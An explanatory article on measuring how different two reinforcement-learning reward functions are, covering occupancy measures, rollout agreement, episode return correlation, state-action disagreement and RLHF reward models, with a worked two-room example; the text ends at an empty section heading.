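# Comparing reward functions without depending on one policy: rollout agreement, state-action disagreement and occupancy measures

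## Reward functions, policies and occupancy measures

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts in an environment, by assigning numbers to what it does. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers, and training pushes the agent towards behaviour that earns a high total. This rule is easy to write down for a board game but not for most other tasks, so researchers often learn a reward function from demonstrations of the task or from people's choices between pairs of recorded attempts. Before training an agent on the learned reward function, they would like to know how much it differs from the one they intended.

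The usual way to evaluate a learned reward function is to train an agent on it and look at what the agent does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call this the rollout method in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It takes a lot of computing, and the results can be hard to interpret. If the agent behaves badly, the learned reward may be wrong, or the reward may be fine and the training may have failed. Good behaviour doesn't prove the reward is right either, because the same reward function can produce quite different behaviour after a small change in the environment. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents direct distances between reward functions as a way to avoid policy training, and as best suited to datasets that contain ground-truth rewards.

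That condition matters because, outside benchmarks, hardly anyone has the intended reward function in a form a computer can evaluate. Gleave and colleagues suggest either training a stand-in on a large set of human data and treating it as the truth, or comparing several learned reward functions with each other and putting more trust in a large cluster that agrees. The second approach seems more vulnerable to errors that every method learns from the same kind of data.

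In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) learn reward functions for pandemic lockdown rules, insulin dosing and highway driving, where experimenting is expensive or dangerous. They score each learned reward by comparing it directly with the true reward, measuring how closely the two rankings of 500 recorded runs match. This doesn't require training an agent on the learned reward. But the runs come from an agent during its training on the true reward, and different runs could give a different score.

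Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, drew random pairs of reward functions in small artificial environments, optimised one of each pair with increasing force, and tracked the other. In 19.3% of their experiments, the second reward peaked and then fell as optimisation of the first continued. I would not apply that percentage to real systems, because random pairs are a poor guide to how often a carefully learned reward fails like this. The pattern is still a reason to want a way to measure how far apart two reward functions are before optimising one of them.

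### The two-room example

An environment small enough to work out by hand illustrates the definitions. It has three *states*, or situations the agent can be in: a hall H, where the agent always starts, and two rooms, A and B. In H, the agent has two *actions*, going to A or going to B. In either room, it can stay or return to H. The *transition dynamics* give the probability of each next state after each action. Here, every action always succeeds.

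The *discount* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives t steps after the start is multiplied by γᵗ. The example uses γ = 0.9 throughout, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 after one step and about 0.35 after ten.

A *reward function* R assigns a number to each transition, which consists of a state, an action and the next state. The comparisons that follow use five reward functions.

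| State | Action | Next state | R₁ | R₂ | R₃ | R₄ | R₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | go to A | A | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| H | go to B | B | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| A | stay | A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.99 |
| A | return | H | 0 | 0 | −4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | stay | B | 0 | 2 | −0.2 | 0.99 | 1 |
| B | return | H | 0 | 0 | −1.1 | 0 | 0 |

R₁ gives a reward of 1 for each step spent staying in A and 0 for everything else. R₂ is the same, except that it also gives 2 for each step spent staying in B. R₄ and R₅ are almost equal, but they give the slightly larger reward in different rooms.

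R₃ is R₁ with *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function that gives each state a number. Here Φ(H) = 1, Φ(A) = 5 and Φ(B) = 2. The reward for going from H to A changes from 0 under R₁ to 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5 under R₃, and the reward for staying in A changes from 1 to 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = 0.5. The two reward functions rank all behaviour in the same order even though their values differ, because shaping shifts the total from a given starting state by the same amount for all behaviour.

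The definition includes the next state because the action doesn't always determine it, as it does in these two rooms. Suppose the door to A were faulty and "go to A" landed the agent in B one time in ten. A reward of 10 for each such accident would then be the same, on average, as a reward of 1 for every attempt. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that one can always average out the next state like this without changing expected total reward, but only for one fixed set of dynamics. If the door were repaired, the first reward would never be given, while the second would still be 1 for every attempt.

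### Policies, returns and regret

A *policy* π gives the probability of each action in each state. The example mainly uses two policies, πA, which goes to A and stays there, and πB, which goes to B and stays there. What πA would do in B makes no difference, since it never gets there. Running a policy produces a *rollout*, a sequence of states and actions often called a "trajectory" or "episode". The *return* of a rollout is its discounted sum of rewards, and the *expected return* J(π) is the average return over the policy's rollouts. Neither πA nor πB involves any chance, so each has a single rollout, and its return equals the expected return.

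Under R₁, the rollout of πA earns 0 for the move out of the hall and then 1 at every step, discounted:

0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9

The rollout of πB earns 0. Under R₂ the same two rollouts earn 9 and 18.

The *policy ordering* of a reward function is its ranking of every policy by expected return. R₁ ranks πA above πB, and R₂ ranks πB above πA. Asking whether two reward functions are "really" the same usually means asking whether they have the same policy ordering. This is a far stricter test than having the same best policy, because two reward functions can share a best policy and still rank all the others differently.

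The *return range* is the highest expected return that any policy gets, minus the lowest. For R₁, the highest is 9 and the lowest is 0, so the range is 9. Both πB and a policy that moves back and forth between H and A without ever staying get 0. For R₂, the range is 18.

*Regret* is the expected return lost, under a given reward function, by using one policy instead of a better one. Under R₁, the regret of using πB instead of πA is 9 − 0 = 9. Under R₂, the regret of using πA instead of πB is 18 − 9, also 9, but this is only half of the return available under R₂, whereas the 9 lost under R₁ is all of it. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) therefore divides regret by the return range. Otherwise, multiplying R₁ by 100 would raise the regret from 9 to 900 without changing what the agent does or should do.

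### The occupancy measure

So far each return has come from adding up rewards step by step along a rollout. Nearly every comparison of reward functions relies in some form on another way to compute this sum.

The *occupancy measure* η of a policy is a list with one entry per transition. Each entry is the expected number of times the policy makes that transition, with later occurrences discounted:

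η(s, a, s′) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a, sₜ₊₁ = s′)

P is the probability that an agent following the policy makes that transition at step t. For πA, the move from H to A happens only at the first step, so its entry is 1. Staying in A happens at every later step, so its entry is 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. All other entries are 0. The entries of πB are the same numbers with the rooms exchanged.

To get from here to the expected return, start with the definition of J and write the average over rollouts as a sum over transitions:

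J(π) = Σₜ γᵗ Σ₍ₛ,ₐ,ₛ′₎ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a, sₜ₊₁ = s′) R(s, a, s′)

This goes through time first, asking at each step which transitions are likely and what they pay. Now exchange the two sums. R(s, a, s′) doesn't depend on t, so it comes out of the sum over time:

J(π) = Σ₍ₛ,ₐ,ₛ′₎ [ Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a, sₜ₊₁ = s′) ] R(s, a, s′)

The bracket is the occupancy measure. Hence

J(π) = Σ₍ₛ,ₐ,ₛ′₎ η(s, a, s′) R(s, a, s′) = η · R

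where the dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up. A shopkeeper does the same when totalling a year's takings by product instead of by day. With infinitely many steps the exchange needs some justification, and discounting supplies it. If no reward is larger in size than some number M, the whole sum of absolute values is at most M/(1 − γ), and a series that converges in this way has the same total in any order. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, give the proof line by line for rewards that depend only on state and action.

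The entries of any occupancy measure add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is useful for checking hand calculations. With γ = 0.9, for example, the total must be 10, so entries of 1 and 9 have the correct total.

| | πA | πB |
|---|---|---|
| Occupancy of going from H to A | 1 | 0 |
| Occupancy of going from H to B | 0 | 1 |
| Occupancy of staying in A | 9 | 0 |
| Occupancy of staying in B | 0 | 9 |
| Occupancy of returning to H | 0 | 0 |
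| Expected return under R₁ | 9 | 0 |
| Expected return under R₂ | 9 | 18 |
| Expected return under R₃ | 8 | −1 |
| Expected return under R₄ | 9 | 8.91 |
| Expected return under R₅ | 8.91 | 9 |

The returns in the R₃ row are 1 × 3.5 + 9 × 0.5 = 8 for πA and 1 × 0.8 + 9 × (−0.2) = −1 for πB. Each is lower than the policy's R₁ return by Φ(H) = 1, the potential of the starting state.

Papers scale the occupancy measure differently. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) multiply it by 1 − γ, so that its entries add up to 1 and are shares of discounted time. On that scale, πA spends 10% of its discounted time on the first move and 90% staying in A. The choice affects only the scale, but returns computed from the shares are ten times too small in this example unless divided by 1 − γ.

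The identity separates a policy's behavior from the rewards for that behavior. The occupancy measure records where a policy goes, and depends on the policy, the dynamics, the starting state and the discount, but not on rewards. The reward function assigns a value to each transition, regardless of how often a policy makes it. Once the occupancy measure of πA is known, evaluating πA under each additional reward function takes one more multiplication and no more rollouts.

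The separation also simplifies the mathematics, because expected return is linear in the occupancy measure but not in the policy. Consider the policy that goes to A and then, at each step there, stays or returns with probability ½. Its action probabilities are halfway between those of πA (return 9 under R₁) and those of the shuttling policy (return 0), but its return is about 3.1 rather than 4.5, because each trip back to the hall takes extra steps. Averaging the occupancy measures of πA and the shuttling policy does give a return of exactly 4.5 under R₁. An agent can achieve that average by tossing a coin once at the start and following one policy or the other from then on.

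Linearity has a consequence for comparing rewards. For any one policy, the gap between its expected returns under two reward functions is

J₂(π) − J₁(π) = η · (R₂ − R₁)

so it is the difference between the rewards, weighted by where that policy spends its time. R₂ and R₁ differ only in the 2 for staying in B. πB gives that transition a weight of 9, and its returns differ by 18. πA gives it a weight of 0, and its returns are identical.

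### What the number should measure

A simple way to compare two reward functions without using policies is the L₂ distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their values. Over the six transitions in the example, R₁ is 2 away from R₂ and about 5.6 away from R₃. R₂ is therefore closer to R₁, even though R₃ orders policies the same way as R₁ and optimizing R₂ sends the agent to the other room. The L₂ distance can also be small between reward functions that order policies in opposite ways, which Skalse and colleagues show with a reward function scaled close to zero and its negative. In the two rooms, 0.01 × R₁ and −0.01 × R₁ are 0.02 apart, but the best policy for the first is among the worst for the second.

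In *STARC*, a shorter account of the same work, Skalse (2025) asks for a distance that is small if and only if optimising either reward function would lead to similar outcomes. A good comparison should therefore reflect differences in which policies the two reward functions favour, and by how much relative to the range of returns that policies can achieve, and ignore all other differences, however large.

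## Agreement on rollouts, and why it depends on the policy

"Agreement on rollouts" can refer to either of two tests. One runs a single policy and scores its rollouts with both reward functions. The other trains a policy on each reward function and checks whether the two policies do equally well. In the two-room example, these tests can give opposite results for the same pair of reward functions.

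### Two tests

For the single-policy test, write G_R(τ) for the return of a rollout τ under a reward function R. The *rollout agreement* of R and R′ on a policy π is the probability that the two returns match, within a tolerance ε:

agreement = P( |G_R(τ) − G_R′(τ)| ≤ ε ), where τ is a random rollout of π

Setting ε = 0 requires exact equality. This works for hand-written rewards like those in the two rooms, but the outputs of two neural networks are almost never exactly equal. A positive ε allows small differences, but someone has to choose it, and it has to grow with the rewards, because multiplying both reward functions by 100 turns a gap of 0.09 into a gap of 9. Another option is to correlate the two returns across rollouts, since correlation doesn't change when the returns are shifted by a constant or multiplied by a positive number. But correlation is undefined when the returns don't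 vary, as happens under πA, which always produces the same rollout.

The two-policy test trains π on R and π′ on R′, then scores the rollouts of both with the same reward function, normally the intended one. If that is R, the test asks whether

|J_R(π) − J_R(π′)| ≤ ε

When training finds the best policy for each reward function, the left side is the regret, under R, of having trained on R′. One can also take a random rollout from each policy and measure how often their returns match exactly or within ε. Correlation is harder to use because the rollouts of two policies don't come in natural pairs. Scoring each policy with its own reward function would be a mistake. For example, πA earns 9 under R₁ and πB earns 9 under ½ × R₂, but these scores are equal only because R₂ was multiplied by ½.

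| Reward functions | Returns of πA's rollout | Exact agreement on πA | Agreement on πA within 0.1 | Returns of the two best policies, both scored by the first reward function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ and R₂ | 9 and 9 | 100% | 100% | 9 and 0 |
| R₁ and R₃ | 9 and 8 | 0% | 0% | 9 and 9 |
| R₄ and R₅ | 9 and 8.91 | 0% | 100% | 9 and 8.91 |

R₁ and R₂ agree completely on rollouts from πA, but a policy trained on R₂ earns none of the reward available under R₁. Training on R₃ gives the same policy as training on R₁, even though the two reward functions never agree.

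### What the policy contributes

The dependence on the policy follows from three premises:

1. The return of a rollout depends only on which transitions it contains and when they happen.
2. The policy affects which transitions a rollout contains.
3. Two reward functions can be equal on some transitions and different on others.

By definition, a rollout's return depends only on the rewards for the transitions it visits. The policy affects which transitions those are, unless the agent's actions make no difference to what happens. Two reward functions can be equal on some transitions and differ on others, as when a learned reward function is right in some situations and wrong in others. A policy that keeps to transitions where the rewards are equal will therefore show full agreement, whatever the rewards are elsewhere, and another policy may show none.

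In the two-room example, let πp be the policy that goes to A with probability p and to B otherwise, and then stays. R₁ and R₂ give equal returns for a rollout that goes to A and returns 18 apart for one that goes to B, so their rollout agreement on πp is exactly p. Someone could report 99% agreement by choosing p = 0.99, or 2% by choosing p = 0.02, without changing either reward function. Adding a tolerance doesn't help, because any value below 18 leaves the agreement at p and any value from 18 up makes it 100%. Rollout disagreement behaves like a count of the state-action pairs on which the rewards differ, weighted by the policy.

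Correlation looks better at first. On πp it is −1 for every p strictly between 0 and 1, which correctly signals that R₁ and R₂ favour opposite rooms. But this happens because πp has only two kinds of rollout, and a line through two points always fits perfectly. Suppose the agent picks one of three plans at the start: going to A and staying, with probability a; going to B and staying, with probability b; or moving back and forth between H and A without ever staying, with probability c. The last plan earns 0 under both reward functions. The average return is 9a under R₁ and 9a + 18b under R₂, and the average product of the two returns is 81a, so the covariance is

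81a − 9a(9a + 18b) = 81a(1 − a − 2b) = 81a(c − b)

The correlation has the same sign. It is positive if the agent shuttles more often than it goes to B, negative if it goes to B more often, and zero if the two are equally likely. If b = 0 and the agent uses both of the other plans, the correlation is exactly 1.

R₁ and R₃ produce the opposite error. Shaping lowers every return from the hall by Φ(H) = 1, so exact agreement is 0% on every policy, although both rewards rank the policies the same way. Setting Φ(H) to 0 would raise exact agreement to 100% on every policy without giving the agent any reason to behave differently. A tolerance of 1 would fix this case, but not the same shaping with Φ(H) = 10. Correlation avoids the error because subtracting a constant from every return doesn't change a correlation.

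### Episode Return Correlation

Gleave and colleagues turn the correlation of returns into a distance called *Episode Return Correlation*, or ERC. Earlier researchers had drawn scatter plots of returns under two reward functions, and ERC summarises such a plot in one number. Take a distribution over rollouts, compute the Pearson correlation ρ between the returns under the two reward functions, and set

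ERC = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated returns, about 0.71 for uncorrelated returns and 1 for perfectly negatively correlated returns. The distribution usually comes from running some policy, so ERC depends on that policy. In PointMaze, a navigation task, one learned reward function was 22 times as far from the true one as another by ERC distance on random rollouts, but only about 1.5 times as far on an expert's rollouts.

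Another problem with ERC, regardless of the policy, is that potential shaping can change it. Shaping changes the return of a rollout by γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. In an endless discounted rollout, the first term vanishes. If every rollout starts in the same state, the second term is constant and does not affect the correlation. If the starting state is random, the second term varies between rollouts and can change the correlation.

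For example, suppose the agent starts in H, A or B with equal probability, goes from H to A, and stays put once it is in a room. The returns from the three starting states are 9, 10 and 0 under R₁, and 8, 5 and −2 under R₃. Their correlation is about 0.93, so the ERC distance is about 0.19, even though the two reward functions rank all policies alike. Raising the potential of A from 5 to 20 increases the distance to about 0.72 without changing how policies are ranked.

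Gleave and colleagues conclude that shaping can push ERC to arbitrary values when the starting state is random. If two reward functions are shaped with the same very large potential, which differs between starting states, then the starting state accounts for nearly all the variation in both returns. The correlation approaches 1 however much the reward functions differed before. Shaping them with opposite potentials pushes it towards −1.

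The error also appeared in experiments on PointMass, a simple task where an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the origin. One reward function gave 1 whenever the agent was within 0.05 of the origin, and another was a shaped version of it. The distance between them should have been 0, but ERC gave 0.56, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37.

### Training on the learned reward

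The rollout method is how people usually run the two-policy test, often without a reference policy to compare with the trained one. The policy comes from training rather than the evaluator's choice, so the result depends on the training algorithm and the environment as well as on the reward.

Gleave and colleagues call it a *false negative* when failed training makes a good reward function look bad. In their example of a *false positive*, a user prefers state A to state B and state B to state C, but the learned reward function ranks them A, C, B. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there, as the user wants. If a later change to the environment makes A unreachable, the agent goes to C, which the user likes least. More rollouts in the original environment would not have revealed this error, because all of them end in A.

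Gleave and colleagues give a second example, which doesn't require closing anything off. On a grid of nine squares, they define two reward functions, Path and Cliff, that have the same best policy when every move succeeds. If the agent may slip sideways, the best policy for Cliff switches to another row, where the agent takes a penalty of 1 to avoid risking a penalty of 4. An evaluator who tests only on the grid without slipping could conclude that the two reward functions are equivalent.

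In a simple control task with three random seeds, evaluation by rollouts took Gleave and colleagues just over four hours, while their direct distance, EPIC, took 17 seconds. A more precise EPIC estimate, with 30 seeds and eight times as many samples, took almost two hours. Rollout evaluation also requires choosing a learning algorithm, a learning rate, a batch size and several other settings, and a bad choice of any of them can produce a false negative.

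### Reward models for language models

Language models offer evidence on a larger scale. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the policy is a language model, a rollout is one answer to a prompt, and a *reward model*, usually learned from people's choices between pairs of answers, scores the whole answer. Training changes the language model and therefore the answers it produces. If agreement depends on the policy, reward models that agree at the start of training may disagree later.

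Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with many near-copies of the same reward model. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in the random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times on the preference data. This gave 25 reward models per task and size. On familiar data the copies were almost equally accurate. The largest averaged 71.4% on a summarisation task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 answers, they ranked different answers first more than half the time.

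Some of those picks may have been near-ties, so measurements taken during training are more informative. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt at regular intervals during RLHF and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell as training went on, especially when the penalty for moving away from the original language model was weak. It was also lower for pairs that didn't share pretraining.

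Averaging several reward models helped somewhat. In best-of-many selection on the summarisation task, summaries picked by a single reward model beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The rate was 87.3% for an average of five reward models with shared pretraining, and 90% for an average of five with separate pretraining. But the reward models also shared errors, which checking whether they agreed would not have caught. On a dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists. After training with three of the five reward models, or with their average, about half of the answers were lists.

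*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) formally explains the drift. When a reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, training finds the best approximation on the answers it was fitted to. As the policy changes, a different approximation becomes the best one. The paper concludes that RLHF may then miss the best policy even with unlimited data. The argument depends on the reward model being unable to fit the true reward perfectly, which seems a safe assumption.

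Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this directly in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They trained five reward models, taking between 0% and 100% of each one's answer pairs from the language model they were about to train and the rest from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A separate, high-quality reward model served as the ground truth. *Accuracy* is the share of answer pairs that a reward model ranks in the same order as the ground truth.

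| Share of training pairs from the policy | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the policy's answers | 66.0% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 61.6% | 58.7% |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | 63.0% | 73.2% | 75.8% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| Reward variance on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 0.616 | 0.555 | 0.438 | 0.314 |

The order of the five reward models almost reverses between the two accuracy rows. Anyone choosing by accuracy on the public dataset would pick the worst one for this policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) similarly warns that some reward models scored well on its own benchmark and were good at selecting among finished answers, but did less well when used for reinforcement learning. These models were built from a different language model than the policy or trained on unfamiliar prompts.

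Measuring accuracy on the policy's own answers isn't enough either. Razin and colleagues built a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave all answers similar scores, and the language model improved much more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models. The accurate model had low *reward variance*, the spread of scores across the answers that the policy tends to give. After one pass through the training prompts, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The negative correlation may not hold in general, because the experiment used only a handful of reward models and one was designed to be accurate but unhelpful.

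Reward variance also depends on the policy. Under R₁, the variance of πp's returns is 81p(1 − p), which is about 20 when the agent goes to each room half the time and 0.8 when it goes to A one time in a hundred. In the second case, the agent can learn very little from R₁. Razin and colleagues prove that which of two reward models trains a policy better can depend on the starting policy. In their experiments with four public reward models, the best one varied with the language model being trained.

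*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) goes further, showing that in a simplified setting with a single prompt, some reward errors do no harm and others even help. If a mediocre answer is much more likely than the best one at the start, rewarding it accurately can leave the policy stuck on it for a long time, and scoring it too low can speed up learning. Errors on very unlikely answers have almost no effect, but only for a limited time, because the maximum probability the theorem allows for such an answer shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

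This is also an objection to distances that ignore the policy, including EPIC. Shang and colleagues point out that an error can change the policy ordering without hurting training, and that a change that preserves the ordering can slow it. They are right about training speed, but someone may want to know what a reward function favours when optimisation succeeds, and measuring how quickly one language model improves doesn't show that.

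In their own experiment, they trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and tried to use the reward models' accuracy to predict how much the language models would improve. A modified accuracy usually predicted this better. It doesn't penalize a wrong ranking if the worse answer still scores below the policy's current average, since training is unlikely to make such an answer more common. Even so, the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving more weight to answers that the policy was likely to produce didn't consistently help, so unlikely answers in the test data are probably not the main reason accuracy predicts improvement so poorly.

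Which of two reward models looks better can change during a training run. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models that are themselves language models, and rates the policies trained with them on a common scale. When the reward models reasoned before judging, the policy trained with a specially trained reward model peaked at 803 points. By step 460 it had fallen to 501, below the 542 of a policy trained with an off-the-shelf reward model. Without reasoning, the specially trained reward model stayed ahead throughout.

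Not every reward model degrades as the policy changes. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, adjusted a reward model's scores so that they could be read as the probability that an answer to a mathematics problem is correct. They used 1,024 labelled answers from other language models and did not adjust the reward model again. Over 25,600 answers produced while they trained a language model, the average gap between the reward model's probabilities and the actual success rate was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge built on the same underlying model. However, Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that makes the reward model, and they trained only one small language model for 100 steps. Harder prompts, like a new policy, also change the answers a reward model has to score. On problems that the language model mostly failed, the reward model's average probability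 was 0.28, although only 17% of answers were correct.

### When one policy is enough, and when several help

Dependence on the policy is not a problem if that policy is the one people will use. Suppose πA is finished and will run in the two rooms as they are. Someone who uses R₂ to work out what πA earns under R₁ gets the right answer, 9, and the error about B doesn't affect this result. For a fixed policy in a fixed environment, rollout agreement is the right measure, and it is correct to weight the differences by that policy's behaviour.

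Agreement on πA's rollouts doesn't establish that πA was a good choice, because that depends on what a policy that goes to B would earn. It also doesn't justify further training on R₂, since the agent would then leave A. As Gleave and colleagues note, if we test a reward function only by observing its outputs, we can predict its effects only on the transitions visited during the test. With language models, we can repeat the test as the policy changes. That would catch a growing disagreement after it appears, but wouldn't help much in choosing a reward model beforehand.

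The other remedy is to use several policies. Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, build a whole sequence of them, from bad to good, and check whether a candidate reward function puts them in the right order. They start from pairs of recorded rollouts in which one is better than the other, and don't need the true reward function. First they imitate the worse rollouts to get a poor policy. From the better rollouts they estimate how valuable each action is to an expert. They then repeatedly shift the poor policy towards the more valuable actions:

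new π(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) · exp(Â(s, a) / α)

Here Â(s, a) is the estimated advantage of action a over the policy's average action in state s, and α controls the size of each step. If the estimates and updates are exact, every policy in the sequence is better than the one before. The candidate reward function then scores rollouts of each policy, and the final measure is the Spearman rank correlation between the policies' order by score and their known order. It is 1 if the orders match and −1 if they are reversed.

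This works well on the two errors from the beginning. The policies πp with p = 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1 improve in that order under R₁. Expected return under R₃ is 9p − 1, so R₃ gives the same order and scores 1. Expected return under R₂ is 18 − 9p, so R₂ gives the reverse order and scores −1. Wang and colleagues also compute the rank correlation separately for each starting state before averaging. In endless rollouts, this removes the problem that shaping causes for ERC, because shaping subtracts the same potential from the returns of all policies that start in the same state.

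A rank correlation ignores the size of the differences, though. If R₄ is the true reward function, the same five policies are still in improving order, and R₅ scores −1, as R₂ did. But training on R₅ instead of R₄ lowers the true return by only 0.09 out of 9, or 1%, while training on R₂ instead of R₁ loses all of it. The method also assumes that the better rollouts come from an expert who is optimal under the true reward. Wang and colleagues defend this as a reasonable approximation when nothing else is known, but the examples people prefer are often just the less bad of two.

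The choice of policies still matters. Because expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, if two reward functions give the same expected return for each of several policies, they also do so for any policy whose occupancy measure is a mixture of those policies' occupancy measures. They can differ on other policies. For example, suppose we add to R₁ a reward of 5 for returning from A to the hall. None of the five policies ever makes that move, so the altered reward function gives each of them the same return as R₁ and gets a perfect score. An agent trained on it would move back and forth between the hall and A, earning about 23.7 under the altered reward and 0 under R₁.

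## Disagreement counted over state-action pairs

The reward function that gives a reward of 5 for returning from A to the hall passed the test on five policies because none of them makes that move. Comparing it with R₁ on every state-action pair reveals the change, since the two functions differ on one of the six pairs. This comparison doesn't need a policy, but someone has to decide how much each pair counts.

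### Counts and averages

*State-action disagreement* is the share of state-action pairs on which two reward functions differ. Give each pair a weight w(s, a), so that the weights add up to 1, and choose a tolerance ε. Then

disagreement = Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ w(s, a) · 1[ |R(s, a) − R′(s, a)| > ε ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. With equal weights and a tolerance of 0, this is the number of disputed pairs divided by the number of all pairs. An evaluator can also choose other weights, and any such choice is a *coverage distribution* D.

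Counting disagreements gives a difference of 0.01 the same weight as a difference of 100. The L¹ distance instead takes a weighted average of the sizes of the differences. The L² distance averages the squared differences and takes the square root, so a few large differences affect it more. Gleave and colleagues define both for any coverage distribution and prove that L¹ is never larger than L².

The equal-weight count uses only the two reward functions and a list of state-action pairs. It doesn't involve a policy, starting state, discount or transition dynamics, so locking the door to A would not change it. It would also show the error in the learned reward function that ranked A, C, B instead of A, B, C, because it includes B and C whether or not the agent goes there.

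If the reward depends on the next state, R(s, a) has to be an average over next states, which makes the count depend on the dynamics. In the faulty-door example, the pair becomes disputed only when someone repairs the door. Comparing whole transitions avoids this but includes transitions that can't happen. The two rooms have 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations of state, action and next state, and 12 of them are impossible.

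The list of pairs is a bigger obstacle, because nobody can write down every camera image a robot might receive or every answer a language model might give. In practice, an evaluator samples pairs, often from a policy's rollouts, and the source of the samples determines D. The comparison then depends on a policy again, though less directly than rollout agreement does. EPIC also needs a coverage distribution.

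### Where the count misleads

The table uses equal weights. Its last row shows the regret from training on the second reward function in each pair, as a share of the first function's return range.

| | R₁ and R₂ | R₁ and R₃ | R₄ and R₅ | 0.01 × R₁ and −0.01 × R₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that differ | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Pairs that differ by more than 0.05 | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
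| Average difference (L¹) | 0.33 | 1.7 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| L² distance | 0.82 | 2.28 | 0.0058 | 0.0082 |
| Share of return range lost | 100% | 0% | 1% | 100% |

(The L² distances are smaller than the 2 and 5.6 given earlier because they average over the six pairs instead of adding them up.)

R₂ looks like a better substitute for R₁ than R₃ does in each of the first four rows, even though training on R₂ loses all of the achievable return under R₁ and training on R₃ loses none of it.

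People can make a similar mistake when they write reward functions. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* observed expert practitioners and found that they typically weighed how good each state-action pair was relative to the others. This led to faulty reward functions, because reinforcement learning maximises cumulative reward. Under R₃, for example, the penalty of 4.1 for returning from A looks heavy, but the agent receives 3.5 for going there, so the discounted total for the round trip is only 3.5 − 0.9 × 4.1 = −0.19.

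The last two columns have the same average difference. Training on the wrong reward function also lowers the return by 0.09 in both cases, which is 1% of the return range in one case and all of it in the other. A count with zero tolerance doesn't depend on the size of the rewards, but a tolerance of 0.05 excludes the disagreement between 0.01 × R₁ and its negative as well as the harmless one between R₄ and R₅.

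The figure of 1 in 6 also depends on how the designer divides the environment into states, because weighting all pairs equally gives a room more influence when it contains more states. Suppose the designer divides room A into ten identical states, perhaps ten positions on the floor, with the same actions and rewards in each. There are now 24 pairs: two in the hall, 20 in A and two in B. R₁ and R₂ still differ only on staying in B, so the disagreement falls from 1/6 to 1/24, although the agent's behaviour and returns haven't changed. Dividing B instead gives ten disputed pairs out of 24, or 42%. With enough states in A, the disagreement can get as close as we like to 0, and with enough in B, to 50%.

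### From pairs to rollouts

Weighting state-action pairs by a policy's occupancy measure avoids this problem. Let d_π be the occupancy measure of π, where d_π(s, a) is the share of discounted time that π spends on the pair (s, a). With these weights, the disagreement is the share of discounted time that π spends on disputed pairs. For R₁ and R₂, this share is 0 for πA and 0.9 for πB. Dividing a room into copies changes neither number, because each policy spends as much time in the copies combined as it did in the original room.

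The gap in expected return, η · (R₁ − R₂), is the same sum with the signed difference in place of the indicator and η in place of d_π. If the rewards differ by at most m on every pair that π visits, the gap is at most m/(1 − γ) times the share of time π spends on disputed pairs. For πB, this bound is 2 × 10 × 0.9 = 18, which equals the actual gap. The bound can be much too high when differences cancel. πA spends all its time on pairs where R₁ and R₃ differ, by at most 3.5, so the bound is 35. The actual gap is 1, because R₃ gives 3.5 more on the first step and a total of 4.5 less on the later ones.

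Two reward functions can differ on a small share of steps and still differ somewhere in most rollouts. Suppose they differ on 1% of steps, independently from one step to the next. The probability that a 100-step rollout contains at least one disputed step is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Without independence, the figure could be as low as 1%, if all the disputed steps fall in one rollout out of a hundred, or as high as 100%, if every rollout contains exactly one. The two-room example is near the low end because an agent that enters B stays there, so the disputed steps are concentrated in a few rollouts. A policy that goes to A 99% of the time spends 0.9% of its discounted time on the disputed pair, and only 1% of its rollouts reach it.

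### How much time a policy can spend on disputed pairs

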